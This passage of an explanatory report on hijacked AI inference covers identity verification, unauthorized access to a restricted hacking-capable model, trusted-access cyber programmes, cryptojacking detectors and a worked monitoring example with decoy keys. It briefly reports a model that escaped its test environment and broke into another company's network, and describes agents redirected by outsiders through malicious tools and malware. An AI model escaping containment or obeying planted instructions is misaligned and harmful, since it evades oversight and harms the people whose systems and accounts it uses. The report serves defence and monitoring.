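Business accounts also obscure the real user, since the provider verifies the company while hundreds of its staff or customers send the requests. Codes for individual users, like OpenAI's safety identifiers, would help link each person's requests if the relay or app developer were honest. In the investment fraud, the man's twenty requests would all have carried the same code. But the operators of a relay built on fraudulent accounts have every reason to supply false codes.

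The privacy risk depends on who holds the identity documents. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces, and a provider that stored passports with those conversations could expose both in one breach. A separate organisation could check the documents and give the provider only a permanent code for each person. The provider could then enforce a ban without learning the person's name, and the police could ask the organisation for the name when they had legal grounds. This would limit the damage from a leak at the provider, but people would still have to trust the organisation with their documents.

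Some honest users would lose access. Most of the authors Zhang and colleagues identified worked in places such as China, where providers restrict access to their models. These researchers would fail a location check however harmless their work. Others lack suitable documents or have good reason to fear a record of what they ask. Many of these people would turn to relays, and their ordinary requests would make it easier for customers who misuse the models to hide. Checking only suspicious accounts causes less of this harm than checking everyone, but it happens after the misuse has started.

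Penalising the companies behind large campaigns would not require identifying every account's user. Anthropic has urged US lawmakers to penalise Chinese developers, pointing out that Alibaba's shares trade in New York. According to Lawfare, action against particular companies is a more promising deterrent than trying to suppress a profitable grey market, but it is linked to the wider trade relationship between the US and China. In mid-June the US government was preparing to put DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies on a trade blacklist, but then held back.

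A provider can also make its answers less useful for training. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. The figure refers to tokens of Claude's reasoning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), so ordinary answers may be as easy to collect as before. Anthropic calls the evidence early. If the result holds, restricting what everyone can extract may work better against distillation than trying to identify each distiller. It would not stop the fake investment firm, which needs only the finished text.

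### Identities for agents

Agents complicate verification because the account holder may not be present when an agent sends a request. One proposal is to give each agent its own identity. In a typical design, the agent would attach a signed statement naming the software and the person or company it works for, and the provider would check the signature before running the model. The signing key could stay in a chip on the owner's device, where a thief could not easily copy it.

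Requiring each request to come from a registered device would help a good deal against stolen API keys. A key found in public code would be useless without the device, so a relay could not add it to its pool. A firm could also tell which of its agents had made a request, and could shut down one agent without cutting off the rest. Relays could still register their own devices, so the provider would have to check who was enrolling them and limit how many each customer could have.

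Agent identities would help much less when an outsider has redirected the agent. In an attack like LeechHijack or the one on Nx, the signature would be genuine, but the provider's records would still name the wrong person as the source of the request. To correct the records, the signed statement would also have to show which instruction led to the request and where that instruction came from. The agent would have to work that out itself, and LeechHijack succeeds because the agent mistakes the outsider's question for part of the user's task.

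Giving agents identities could reduce privacy more than a single passport check does. If an agent used the same identity for shopping, email and medical appointments, the companies it dealt with could combine their records into a detailed account of its owner's life. Using separate identities for different services would reduce this risk but make it harder to connect misuse across services. Small developers would also need someone to vouch for their software. If only a few large companies could do that, they would gain considerable power over which agents people can use.

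## Models reserved for approved users

Most people who hijack inference get something they could have bought, though sometimes only at a higher price. Outsiders stand to gain more from a model that its developer withholds from nearly everyone. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, and a few outsiders began using it the same day.

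### How outsiders got into Mythos Preview

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for Anthropic, describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, so it set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

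Anthropic had a commercial reason to make its model sound formidable, and Sam Altman of its competitor OpenAI called the publicity "fear-based marketing". An outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding flaws.

On 21 April, two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the first day. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed source, who also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration.

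The group needed little technical skill. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group used the contractor's access and guessed the model's location with the help of details about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

The group used the model regularly, though not for hacking, according to Bloomberg's source. The source had an obvious interest in making the group look harmless, but no report has linked the group to an attack. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

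The reports describe people using the model where it was already running, not copying its parameters, so "leaked" is the wrong word, and Anthropic could still shut them out. But the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, and Anthropic's wording suggests that the company learned of the problem from outside. A monitor that looked only for hacking requests would have missed the group's use of the model.

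David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if "some random Discord online forum" could get in, China must have got in too. The only evidence he offered was how easy it had been to get in.

### Approved users with looser safeguards

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, instead verifies people who defend computer systems and then has its models refuse them less often. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. In April, OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

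OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the difference with two examples. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in a popular web framework. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers help with detection and repair, but it gives an approved user the exploit. The user then asks to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5 declines this even for an approved user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group, writes the program to do it and tests it on a local copy.

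The company says that GPT-5.5-Cyber is not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only more permissive. An outsider who hijacked an approved account would therefore get roughly the same capabilities as any paying customer, without most of the refusals. The value of such an account depends on how well the ordinary safeguards work, because an attacker who can defeat them with a simple jailbreak doesn't need approved access. Simple techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards in Fasano and colleagues' tests, which suggests that approved access to a well-protected model would be worth stealing.

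Anthropic now combines both approaches. In June, it released a model of the same class as Mythos Preview to the public, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI has split its access programme into two tiers, Daybreak Red and Daybreak Blue, the tier for most defenders, according to it-daily's *OpenAI Introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber Security Model*.

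The Chinese developer Z.ai let only vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and then published the parameters for anyone to download.

### Why every approved account is a way in

When a provider relies on a list of approved users rather than on a model's refusals, an attacker has to become an approved user or take over an approved user's account, and can target the least careful one. Lindner thought thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview across the 40 or so companies in the programme. "The more they add to this elite group," he said, the more likely the model was to reach someone who shouldn't have it.

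The more users a provider approves, the more likely it is that at least one will lose control of their access. If each of *n* users has a probability *p* of losing control in a year, and the losses are independent, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 10% with 100 users and 86% with 2,000. Halving each person's risk would still leave a 63% chance with 2,000 users. These probabilities are invented, and real losses are not independent, since one flaw in a vendor's system could expose many users at once. But the example shows why a provider that approves thousands of people should plan for a breach.

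A hijacked security account is also harder to spot than a hijacked account at a restaurant chain. Suppose malware like the Nx code starts the coding agent of a penetration tester whose firm has approval. A request for an exploit would look strange from most customers, but she makes such requests every day. OpenAI says it pairs its most permissive access with misuse monitoring and limits on approved uses, so it could compare the target of an attack with the systems her firm may test. That check would catch a request to attack a stranger's website, but not a request to write an exploit for common software on a test machine, because the hijacker need not name the real victim.

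OpenAI has made approved accounts harder to steal. Since 1 June 2026, it has required individuals who use its most permissive models to turn on phishing-resistant sign-in. Organisations can instead declare that their own sign-in system resists phishing. This should stop a thief who has tricked somebody into revealing a password. It does much less against malware on a machine where the user has already signed in, and it does nothing to stop an approved user from deliberately sharing access.

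The company also warns that it may limit permissive models where it cannot see how they are used, such as with customers whose prompts it does not store or developers who reach its models through another company's platform. The Mythos group got in through a vendor, so the second concern is well founded.

A shorter list of approved users is easier to monitor, but it leaves out people with good reasons to have access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a US export order shut down some versions of Mythos in June 2026. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept the preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access.

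### What an attacker can run without an account

The main objection to worrying about hijacked access is that an attacker can instead run an open-weight model, out of any provider's reach. How much he gives up in ability depends on how far these models trail the closed ones:

| Who measured it | Open-weight model | Result for hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier |
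| AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to closed models released four to seven months earlier |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, released August 2026 | Level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier |

The first result comes from CAISI, and the second from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025. The third comes from Lee and Barry (2026), *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. The three results come from different tests, so the longer gap in October does not show that open models had fallen further behind since the summer.

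These figures leave some doubt about whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues say that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived", citing GLM-5.3. But Epoch's gap of six to seven months, counted back from August, leads to January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. This implies that GLM-5.3 was still behind it overall. Both could be right if GLM-5.3 is better at building exploits than at other parts of hacking. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in warning about Z.ai's models.

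GLM-5.3 is capable enough to cause harm. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which the model attacked six recent releases of Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and the model worked backwards from the fix to the flaw to produce a web page that could read the files of anyone who visited it. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing, so a criminal could pay for one without hijacking anything.

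Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes from this kind of progress that restricting access now makes little difference. He cites a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and reads it as an admission that governments can't confine these abilities to well-meaning users. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, goes further, arguing that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, so they would gain more from a private agent that helps with many tasks than from a highly capable one whose use a provider monitors.

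Saxe's argument is persuasive for ordinary crime but weaker for an attacker who needs one exploit that only the best model can build. "Moot" overstates the case for that attacker, because an open-weight model that matches last winter's best closed model does not match this winter's. Each new restricted model reopens the gap for some months.

### When hijacking would matter most

The size of that gap matters most, and in April 2026 the gap was unusually wide. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, and open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, an open equivalent should have appeared 11 to 14 months later, between March and June 2027. But GLM-5.3 came close after about five months. During those five months, a hijacked Mythos account offered capabilities that outsiders could not get from a model they could download, and defenders had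 only begun to fix the flaws that Mythos could exploit.

A capability gap between models matters most in long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step of a break-in right 99% of the time and another 97%. Over five steps, the better model succeeds in 95% of attempts and the weaker one in 86%, a difference that hardly justifies stealing access. Over 100 steps, the rates are 37% and 5%. Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so the actual difference may be smaller, but a small lead still matters more as a task gets longer.

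The attacker can make up for a weaker model by trying more often. In this example, he would need about 21 attempts per success instead of three. That is acceptable if he can afford the computing and the failures don't alert the victim. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open models are much cheaper to run, which makes the extra attempts more affordable.

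Because computing is scarce, some attackers have a reason to hijack servers even when the model is free. GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters, at one byte each, fill 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. An attacker can rent the hardware for a few exploits, but 1,000 exploits at Epoch's price would cost $1 million, about as much as intruders ran up in charges at some of the organisations in Google's report. The attacker behind the agent in Symantec's honeypot was trying to get such computing free from strangers' servers.

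A state with its own data centres has plenty of computing, so it would gain from a hijacked account only if the model was better than anything it could run itself. A small criminal group might gain from both the computing and the better model, but it is less likely to have a plan that needs the best model for 100 steps. The most worrying case is a skilled group with little computing and a difficult target.

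Even that group would struggle to keep using a restricted model for long. Few organisations have access to one, so an attacker who loses an account may not have another to switch to, whereas a relay for public models does. Restriction therefore works better against long attacks than the number of possible ways in suggests, provided that somebody notices the intruder. In the April case, it appears that nobody did for two weeks.

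### Whether hijacked inference has caused a catastrophe

As of early December 2026, no known case of hijacked inference has killed large numbers of people or shut down essential services across a region. The worst documented results are large bills, abusive images, fraud and stolen credentials.

AI has carried out serious attacks that are not known to have involved hijacked access. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US defence consultancy Booz Allen, lists a large espionage campaign that AI conducted almost entirely by itself, and an intrusion into several government organisations in an Asian country by suspected Chinese attackers. It also describes a model that escaped its test environment in July and broke into another company's network, though that model was not working for an outsider.

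GLM-5.3 gave everyone abilities similar to those a hijacked account would provide, so its spread gives a rough idea of what one such account could do. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his argument from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become freely available in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he had seen little public evidence of new harm. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in late October. Lambert largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it.

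The disclosures are ambiguous evidence because defenders who find and repair flaws also add to the count. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, defenders had been using Mythos for months. An attacker using a hijacked account in April would have faced software with many more unrepaired flaws, so the calm in September is weaker evidence about April than Lambert first suggested.

The clean record is stronger evidence that there have been no disasters than that there have been no attempts. A catastrophe would be hard to miss, but investigators might never learn that the attacker had prepared it with somebody else's model. The record is also short, since Mythos Preview is only eight months old. Nearly all of the evidence concerns hacking, so it is weak evidence about hijacked access to a model that could help with, for instance, a biological weapon.

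## What the detection of illicit cryptomining teaches

Researchers would know more about how often people hijack models if victims and providers caught more thefts. Defenders have had much more practice detecting cryptojacking than model hijacking. Miners were abusing free software-build services as early as 2014, and researchers have since tested many detectors on real mining programs. The older figures are out of date because the currencies and mining programs have changed, but the methods are still useful.

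A cryptocurrency network pays whoever solves the puzzle attached to the next block of transactions. Miners look for the solution by running the same calculation, called a hash, on one input after another, so their chance of winning depends on their computing power. *MineSweeper* (Konoth, Vineti and colleagues, 2018) explains that miners usually join a pool, whose server hands out work and shares the reward. An illicit miner therefore has to repeat one calculation for a long time, stay in contact with a pool and name a wallet to receive the money, while someone who steals inference doesn't have to do any of these things.

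### Miners on free build services

When a programmer submits a change to a software project, a continuous integration (CI) service automatically copies the project to its own computers, builds it, runs the tests and reports the result. Programmers write the commands for these steps, so they can include one that runs a mining program.

*Crypto miners are killing free CI*, an article by the continuous integration (CI) provider LayerCI, links the abuse of free plans to rising cryptocurrency prices. The total value of cryptocurrencies grew from $190 billion in January 2020 to $2 trillion in April 2021, and attacking free plans became profitable enough to be a full-time job. The Record's *Crypto mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* lists ten services that miners abused, including GitHub, GitLab and Microsoft Azure. When their free credit ran out, the miners registered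 new accounts and started again.

Cryptominers that run on build services closely parallel hijacked inference because their jobs resemble ordinary work. Building and testing a large program also keeps processors busy, so a heavy load is weak evidence of mining. In *Robbery on DevOps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) instead searched GitHub repositories and the build services' logs for details that a miner has to specify, such as the wallet address and the name of the pool's server.

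The researchers found 1,974 cases from 30 campaigns, involving 12 cryptocurrencies. The paper's abstract mentions 11 mainstream CI platforms, while a graphic on the team's poster shows 23 victims, perhaps because it includes smaller services. Some of the mining lasted as long as 33 months. The true number of cases is probably higher, because the method misses miners who kept both the wallet and the pool out of the repositories and logs.

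The miners earned more than $20,000 a month, an average of about $33 for each of the 607 GitHub accounts in the study, which suggests that a single account needed to do very little. But the accounts used only 104 wallets, or about six accounts per wallet on average, so a wallet address could link accounts that otherwise looked unrelated.

Stolen inference has no wallet to search for, because the answer usually returns to the thief over the same connection as the request. The nearest equivalents are a payment card shared by many accounts, which helped Anthropic link accounts to DeepSeek, and the server where a malicious tool sends its answers.

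### Slowing miners down instead of catching them

Li and colleagues considered reliable detection too difficult and proposed making mining unprofitable instead. Their program, Cijitter, looks for the steady, very frequent memory access typical of mining and adds small delays to jobs that show it. Miners work through a series of tasks with time limits, so the delays hurt them far more than they hurt a programmer waiting for a build.

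In the team's tests, this made mining unprofitable, while 94.3% of ordinary CI jobs took less than 10% longer. On a service that runs 10,000 builds a day, about 570 would be delayed by 10% or more. A false alarm does little harm, since the programmer waits a little longer but keeps her account and gets her result. A service that only slows flagged jobs can therefore use a much less accurate detector than a service that suspends accounts.

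Delays would not deter most thieves of inference, because a language model's answer is almost as useful ten seconds later, whereas a mining result is worthless once the task has expired. A better lesson for AI providers is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A provider could lower the usage limit or add a check when signs of abuse are weak, and suspend the account only when the evidence is strong.

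### PurpleUrchin and its 130,000 accounts

*The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) described a much more automated operation, which Sysdig named PurpleUrchin. PurpleUrchin regularly rotated accounts on several build services and used more than 130 software packages on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run programs.

Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* (January 2023) gives a fuller account, based on more than 250 gigabytes of the operation's data. The group behind the operation, which Unit 42 places in South Africa, created more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 on the hosting service Heroku. At its peak in November 2022, it was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute.

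The group had automated nearly every step. Its software filled in the sign-up form, solved the image CAPTCHA, retrieved the confirmation code from an email account and created a project to run the mining jobs. Other components traded the mined coins on several exchanges.

Some accounts used free allowances, and others ran up charges that the group never paid, probably by using fake or stolen credit cards. One of the largest unpaid balances Unit 42 found was $190, though its researchers suspect others were much larger. A company might write off $190 without investigating, and an alert set for unusually large bills would miss it.

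The stronger evidence came from looking at the accounts together, since they appeared faster than any person could create them and their projects came from the same template. AI providers face the same problem with account pools like Poison Claude's.

### Four kinds of detector

Miners can be detected by their network traffic. *CJ-Sniffer* (Feng, Li and Sisodia, 2022) examines the messages between miners and pools. A pool sends new tasks at a steady pace, because old ones expire as the network adds blocks. The messages are short, and their timing doesn't depend on anyone typing or clicking. CJ-Sniffer needs only the size, time, addresses and protocol of each packet, so it can detect mining without reading the contents.

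It first discards connections whose packets are the wrong size. It then compares the gaps between incoming packets with those in known mining traffic. Let F(x) be the share of gaps in the new connection that last no more than x seconds, and G(x) the same share for known mining. The program finds the largest difference between the two:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

A connection counts as mining if D is below a limit, which becomes stricter as more packets arrive. With the paper's settings and a large reference sample, the limit is about 0.39 after ten gaps between packets and 0.12 after 100, so a match based on ten gaps is much weaker evidence than one based on 100.

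Feng and colleagues tested the program on about 750 hours of mining traffic and 2,000 hours of other traffic from a campus and a laboratory. They report more than 99% accuracy with almost no false alarms, but only when the program had enough time. For a slow miner, at 500 hashes a second, the program was 53% accurate after five minutes and wrongly flagged 21% of other traffic. After 65 minutes it made no mistakes.

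Code signatures instead identify the calculation itself. Konoth and colleagues studied websites that secretly mined cryptocurrency on visitors' computers. Their program, MineSweeper, counted the mathematical operations in a site's code and compared them with those of five functions that the usual mining algorithm needs. Changing the names in the code would not hide these functions.

The team collected 748 code modules from popular websites, but only 40 were distinct. MineSweeper identified all 36 miners among them and cleared the four harmless modules. The detection rate is impressive, but four harmless modules are far too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A program that wrongly flagged half of all harmless modules would still clear all four about 6% of the time.

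The same study shows that lists of known mining addresses miss many active sites. When the team revisited 1,735 websites that had been mining two months earlier, a tool using such a list found 272 still active. MineSweeper found 785, including all of those 272. Browser mining has since declined. Coinhive, the best-known service for it, closed in March 2019, and Li and colleagues explain that changes to the main cryptocurrencies made them too demanding to mine in a browser.

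A third approach measures how a program uses the machine. Processors have built-in counters for events such as reading from memory, and *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019) describes an early detector that uses them. MineSweeper also included a test of this kind. The mining algorithm constantly reads from fast memory, and the miners did so about 15 times as often, on average, as the browser games they were compared with.

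*CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim et al., 2025) detects miners by monitoring system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. It first looks for suspicious machines and then for the program responsible. The team tested it with 123 real miners and five common server programs, including Apache and MySQL. The F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most miners and most of its alarms are correct, averaged 96% for machines and 92% for programs. The two steps together took about 85 seconds, which is fast enough for miners that run for months.

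CryptoGuard itself used little processing power, but the server programs used about 11% more while it was running. The tests used miners from 2021 and did not include software builds or AI training, which can be as demanding as mining.

Cloud companies can also inspect a rented machine from outside. These machines are usually virtual and share physical hardware with others under a control program called a hypervisor. Google Cloud's *VM Threat Detection overview* describes a service that reads a virtual machine's memory through the hypervisor when the customer creates the machine and every 30 minutes after that. The service looks for known mining programs and for characteristic constants in their code, and also uses processor counters and the load from each program.

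The service runs outside the virtual machine, so an intruder who controls the machine can't simply switch it off. But it can't scan machines with encrypted memory or Arm processors, and it covers few Windows miners. The 30-minute interval is also better suited to catching miners that run for days than those that run in short build jobs. Google's overview gives no detection or false-alarm rate, which makes the service hard to compare with the academic detectors.

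### What happened when miners slowed down or changed their code

Miners soon learned that a processor running at full capacity attracts attention. By 2018, many browser miners were limiting themselves to about a quarter of the processor's capacity. Park and colleagues tested what this does to a detector based on processor usage and to two based on system calls:

| Processor use by the miner | Detector based on processor usage (F1) | Earlier system-call detector (F1) | CryptoGuard (F1) |
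|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 98% | 91% | 98% |
| 50% | 98% | 91% | 98% |
| 25% | 33% | 90% | 98% |
| 12.5% | 33% | 91% | 98% |

A slower miner is much harder to detect from processor load alone, but it still makes the same kinds of system calls. MineSweeper's memory test also worked well on slower miners. A miner limited to 20% of the processor still read from the fastest memory about 14 times as often as a browser game.

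Slowing down can even create a new clue. Feng and colleagues found that illicit miners usually run less steadily than miners approved by the machine's owner, partly because they slow down when the owner needs the machine. CJ-Sniffer uses this difference to tell the two apart.

Miners that change their code to avoid detection have mixed results. Park and colleagues note that private pools, unusual ports and encryption defeat fixed rules about network traffic. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) points out that pointless extra operations can mislead a detector that counts instructions, and proposes tracing how data moves through the program as well. CryptoGuard can also miss a miner that spreads its system calls among several programs or mixes them with ordinary activity.

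*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found similar tactics on sites where people share AI applications. The study identified 43 applications containing mining code, 42 on Hugging Face and one on Replicate. Some contained a mining program renamed to look like ordinary software. Others mined while the site was still building the application, before the finished application could be monitored. The one on Replicate was described as a tool for enlarging images and specified expensive Nvidia A100 chips, which its users would have paid for.

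But evading detection usually costs a miner money. Konoth and colleagues calculated that a miner who earns $100 on a fast desktop computer would earn $25 by running at a quarter of full speed, and $15 if he also switched to an older code format that MineSweeper's signatures didn't cover. The same two changes would have reduced the income of the most profitable campaign in their study from about $31,000 a month to $4,400.

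Slowing down similarly limits a thief of inference, because he gets fewer answers. But he can easily reword a request, and the answer may be just as good. A filter that looks for known prompts is therefore easier to evade than one that looks for the calculations in a mining program. A prompt filter still helps against careless attackers, such as those behind the Nx malware, who sent nearly identical requests to many people's agents.

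### Why an accurate detector can be mostly wrong

The high scores in this research should be read with caution. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (Chakravorty and Elsayed, 2026) found no public dataset of mining in the cloud, so it used two other sets of network data, one from household devices and one of general network attacks. Its results therefore can't show how well miners are detected, but they do show how a test can overstate a detector's performance.

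On the household data, five of the six models were about 96% accurate. The test contained 104,381 normal events and 3,005 attacks. Each of the five missed only about 100 attacks but raised more than 3,900 false alarms, so about 57% of the events it flagged were harmless. A program that labelled every event normal would have caught no attacks but scored 97%, higher than any of the five.

The sixth model raised only 17 false alarms, but it missed 828 attacks, more than a quarter of the total. A company with few analysts might still prefer it, because they could investigate every alarm.

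CryptoGuard's results would look different in practice for the same reason. Half the samples in its tests came from machines running a miner. One version of its first stage wrongly flagged about 4% of the clean samples. If one machine in 1,000 had a miner, that stage would raise about 40 false alarms for every true one, although the second stage would remove some of the false alarms.

Chakravorty and Elsayed also found that one model had scored almost 100% on the household data by using the timestamps. The dataset's creators had recorded the attacks in blocks, so the time of an event revealed whether it was an attack. A test of stolen inference could go wrong in the same way if researchers sent all the stolen requests from one account or on one afternoon, because the detector might learn to recognise the account or the date.

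On the general attack data, the models were more than 99.5% accurate when the test contained only kinds of attack that were in the training data. When new kinds were added, accuracy fell to 77–80%, and the models missed some kinds entirely. Park and colleagues' first-stage test has a related weakness. They trained the detector on the first 168 seconds of each recording and tested it on the last 90, so the test shows that it recognises the same miners a little later, but not that it would recognise a new one.

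A detector for hijacked inference needs a harder test. Its developers could, for instance, train it on cases of stolen keys and test it on cases of redirected agents.

### Which signals carry over to hijacked inference

A mining program on a rented server is an unauthorized program running alongside the customer's own. Stolen inference usually runs on the provider's hardware, using the same model and software as other customers' requests. The victim cannot inspect those machines and may see only a bill. The provider can inspect them, but it would find a model answering questions, as it normally does.

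| Signal | Why it reveals mining | Does it carry over to hijacked inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise in the bill | Miners use as much computing as they can | Yes, for resale; no, for small thefts through a tool |
| Activity in an unused region or service | The firm has no reason to run anything there | Yes; intruders also switch on AI services that victims never used |
| Leaked key or activity on a dormant account | It often comes before the mining | Yes, when the thief uses a stolen credential |
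| Many new accounts at once | One free allowance earns very little | Yes, but only the provider can see it |
| Work at night or at weekends | Intruders expect fewer people to be watching | Partly; some firms run agents around the clock |
| Unusual outgoing connections | The miner has to reach a pool | Yes, for malicious tools and malware; no, for a key used elsewhere |
| Regular timing of messages | The pool sends tasks at a steady pace | Mostly no; requests follow the work of people and agents |
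| Steady processor load | One calculation runs without a break | Only on the victim's own hardware |
| Code signatures and memory scans | Mining needs recognisable calculations | Mostly no; the model software is legitimate |
| Wallet address | The miner needs to be paid | Not directly; a shared payment card can link accounts |

The cryptomining signals most useful for detecting hijacked inference concern how an intruder got access and how much he spends, because they don't depend on what he runs. Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices* distinguishes events that often come before mining from signs that mining has begun. The events that come before include a service account key leaked on GitHub, activity on a dormant account and changes made through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. A thief who wants a language model may leave the same traces, so a firm that already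 watches for them needs few changes. The signs that mining has begun include known mining code and mining pool addresses, which would not help detect hijacked inference.

Google Cloud also advises firms to monitor their security inbox continuously, since miners often start at night, at weekends and on holidays. Continuous monitoring matters at least as much for stolen inference, because losses in the cases Google reported in November sometimes passed $100,000 in a day. A firm that doesn't read a Friday evening alert until Monday could lose far more than the $190 that PurpleUrchin left unpaid on one account.

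Monitoring outgoing connections helps detect only some kinds of hijacking. If malware sends an agent's answers to an unfamiliar server, the firm may notice the connection. If a malicious tool runs on its author's server, the agent contacts that server as part of its normal work, so the connection is less revealing. If a stranger uses a stolen key from their own computer, none of the traffic passes through the firm's network.

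Processor load helps detect hijacked inference mainly on unprotected model servers. The owner can see the graphics chips working while nobody in the office is using the model. A signature scan would find only Ollama or a similar program, which the owner installed. But load is weaker evidence on a busy server, because a stranger's requests look much like the owner's.

Konoth and colleagues advise defenders to look for properties of mining that a miner can't remove without crippling it. Stolen inference has very few such properties. A thief can vary his prompts, accounts and network addresses, but he still has to use tokens and receive the answers. A reseller serving thousands of customers uses so many tokens that the victims' bills or the provider's usage records should eventually reveal him, although spreading the work over many accounts delays this. A fraudster who needs only 20 pieces of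 text for a fake investment firm may never use enough tokens to stand out.

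## Monitoring for hijacked inference, worked through

It takes several kinds of checks to catch both a reseller who uses millions of tokens and a fraudster who needs only 20 answers, and each check causes false alarms, interrupts work or reduces privacy. This section uses an invented company to illustrate these drawbacks with numbers.

Tidewell is a freight company whose agents read shipping documents and fill in customs forms. They run 2,000 sessions a day, one per shipment, on a model that Tidewell uses through a cloud platform. Each session costs about 25 cents, so a normal day costs about $500. The agents also use 12 outside tools over MCP for tasks such as looking up tariffs. All the figures about Tidewell are illustrative.

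### Credentials that are little use to a thief

Tidewell gives each agent its own credential, which expires after an hour, works with one model in one region, and cannot create other credentials or switch on new services. Google's November report gives similar advice, and Sugue recommends restricting keys by model and usage.

The thefts that Read and McCarthy traced in October show how much such limits can help. In the first test, the thief tried Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then Claude Opus 5.5, which worked. A later check showed that one of the keys worked with every model the thief tried except Fable. Heavy traffic began four days in, 22 seconds after a script at the same address checked the account's quotas.

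A credential that lasted an hour would have expired long before then. One restricted to a single model would have failed the first test unless the thief happened to request that model. Tidewell's software always requests the same model, so a refused request for any other model should trigger an immediate alert. False alarms would come mainly from developers trying a different model.

Some outside platforms need a longer-lasting key, which Tidewell can restrict to the platform's network addresses. In the Wiz cases, a vendor's computers had previously used both keys, but the first test came from a household connection, which an address restriction would have blocked. The restriction is much weaker against an intruder inside the customer's cloud account. TechRadar describes an intruder who used stolen access to set up publicly reachable relays, and requests from such a relay may come from the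 victim's addresses.

Tidewell could apply all of these rules in one place by sending every request through a gateway, but the gateway would then need its own protection. According to Antipov, Google's investigators also described attacks on a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway that let intruders become administrators.

### Decoy keys

A decoy key looks real but gives access to nothing. Tidewell can leave one in a private code repository and a different one on each developer's machine, where malware like the Nx code would search. Any attempt to use a decoy sets off an alert, and Tidewell can tell from which decoy was used where the thief has been. False alarms should be very rare, because no legitimate software uses the decoys.

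Decoys have already detected credential theft, including by the 17 free relays that used researchers' AWS credentials. Decoys can't reveal a malicious tool that redirects an agent, because that attack doesn't involve stealing a key.

In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) apply the idea to agents that handle credentials while reading text from strangers. They generated decoys in the format of real keys and set the alarm threshold by split conformal prediction, which needs only harmless examples. With 999 examples and a target of 1% false alarms, for instance, the threshold would be the 990th-lowest score. A new harmless case would then exceed it at most 1% of the time on average, provided it resembled the earlier ones. Their experiments were small and controlled, so they have not shown that the method works against real thieves.

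### Why a daily bill comes too late

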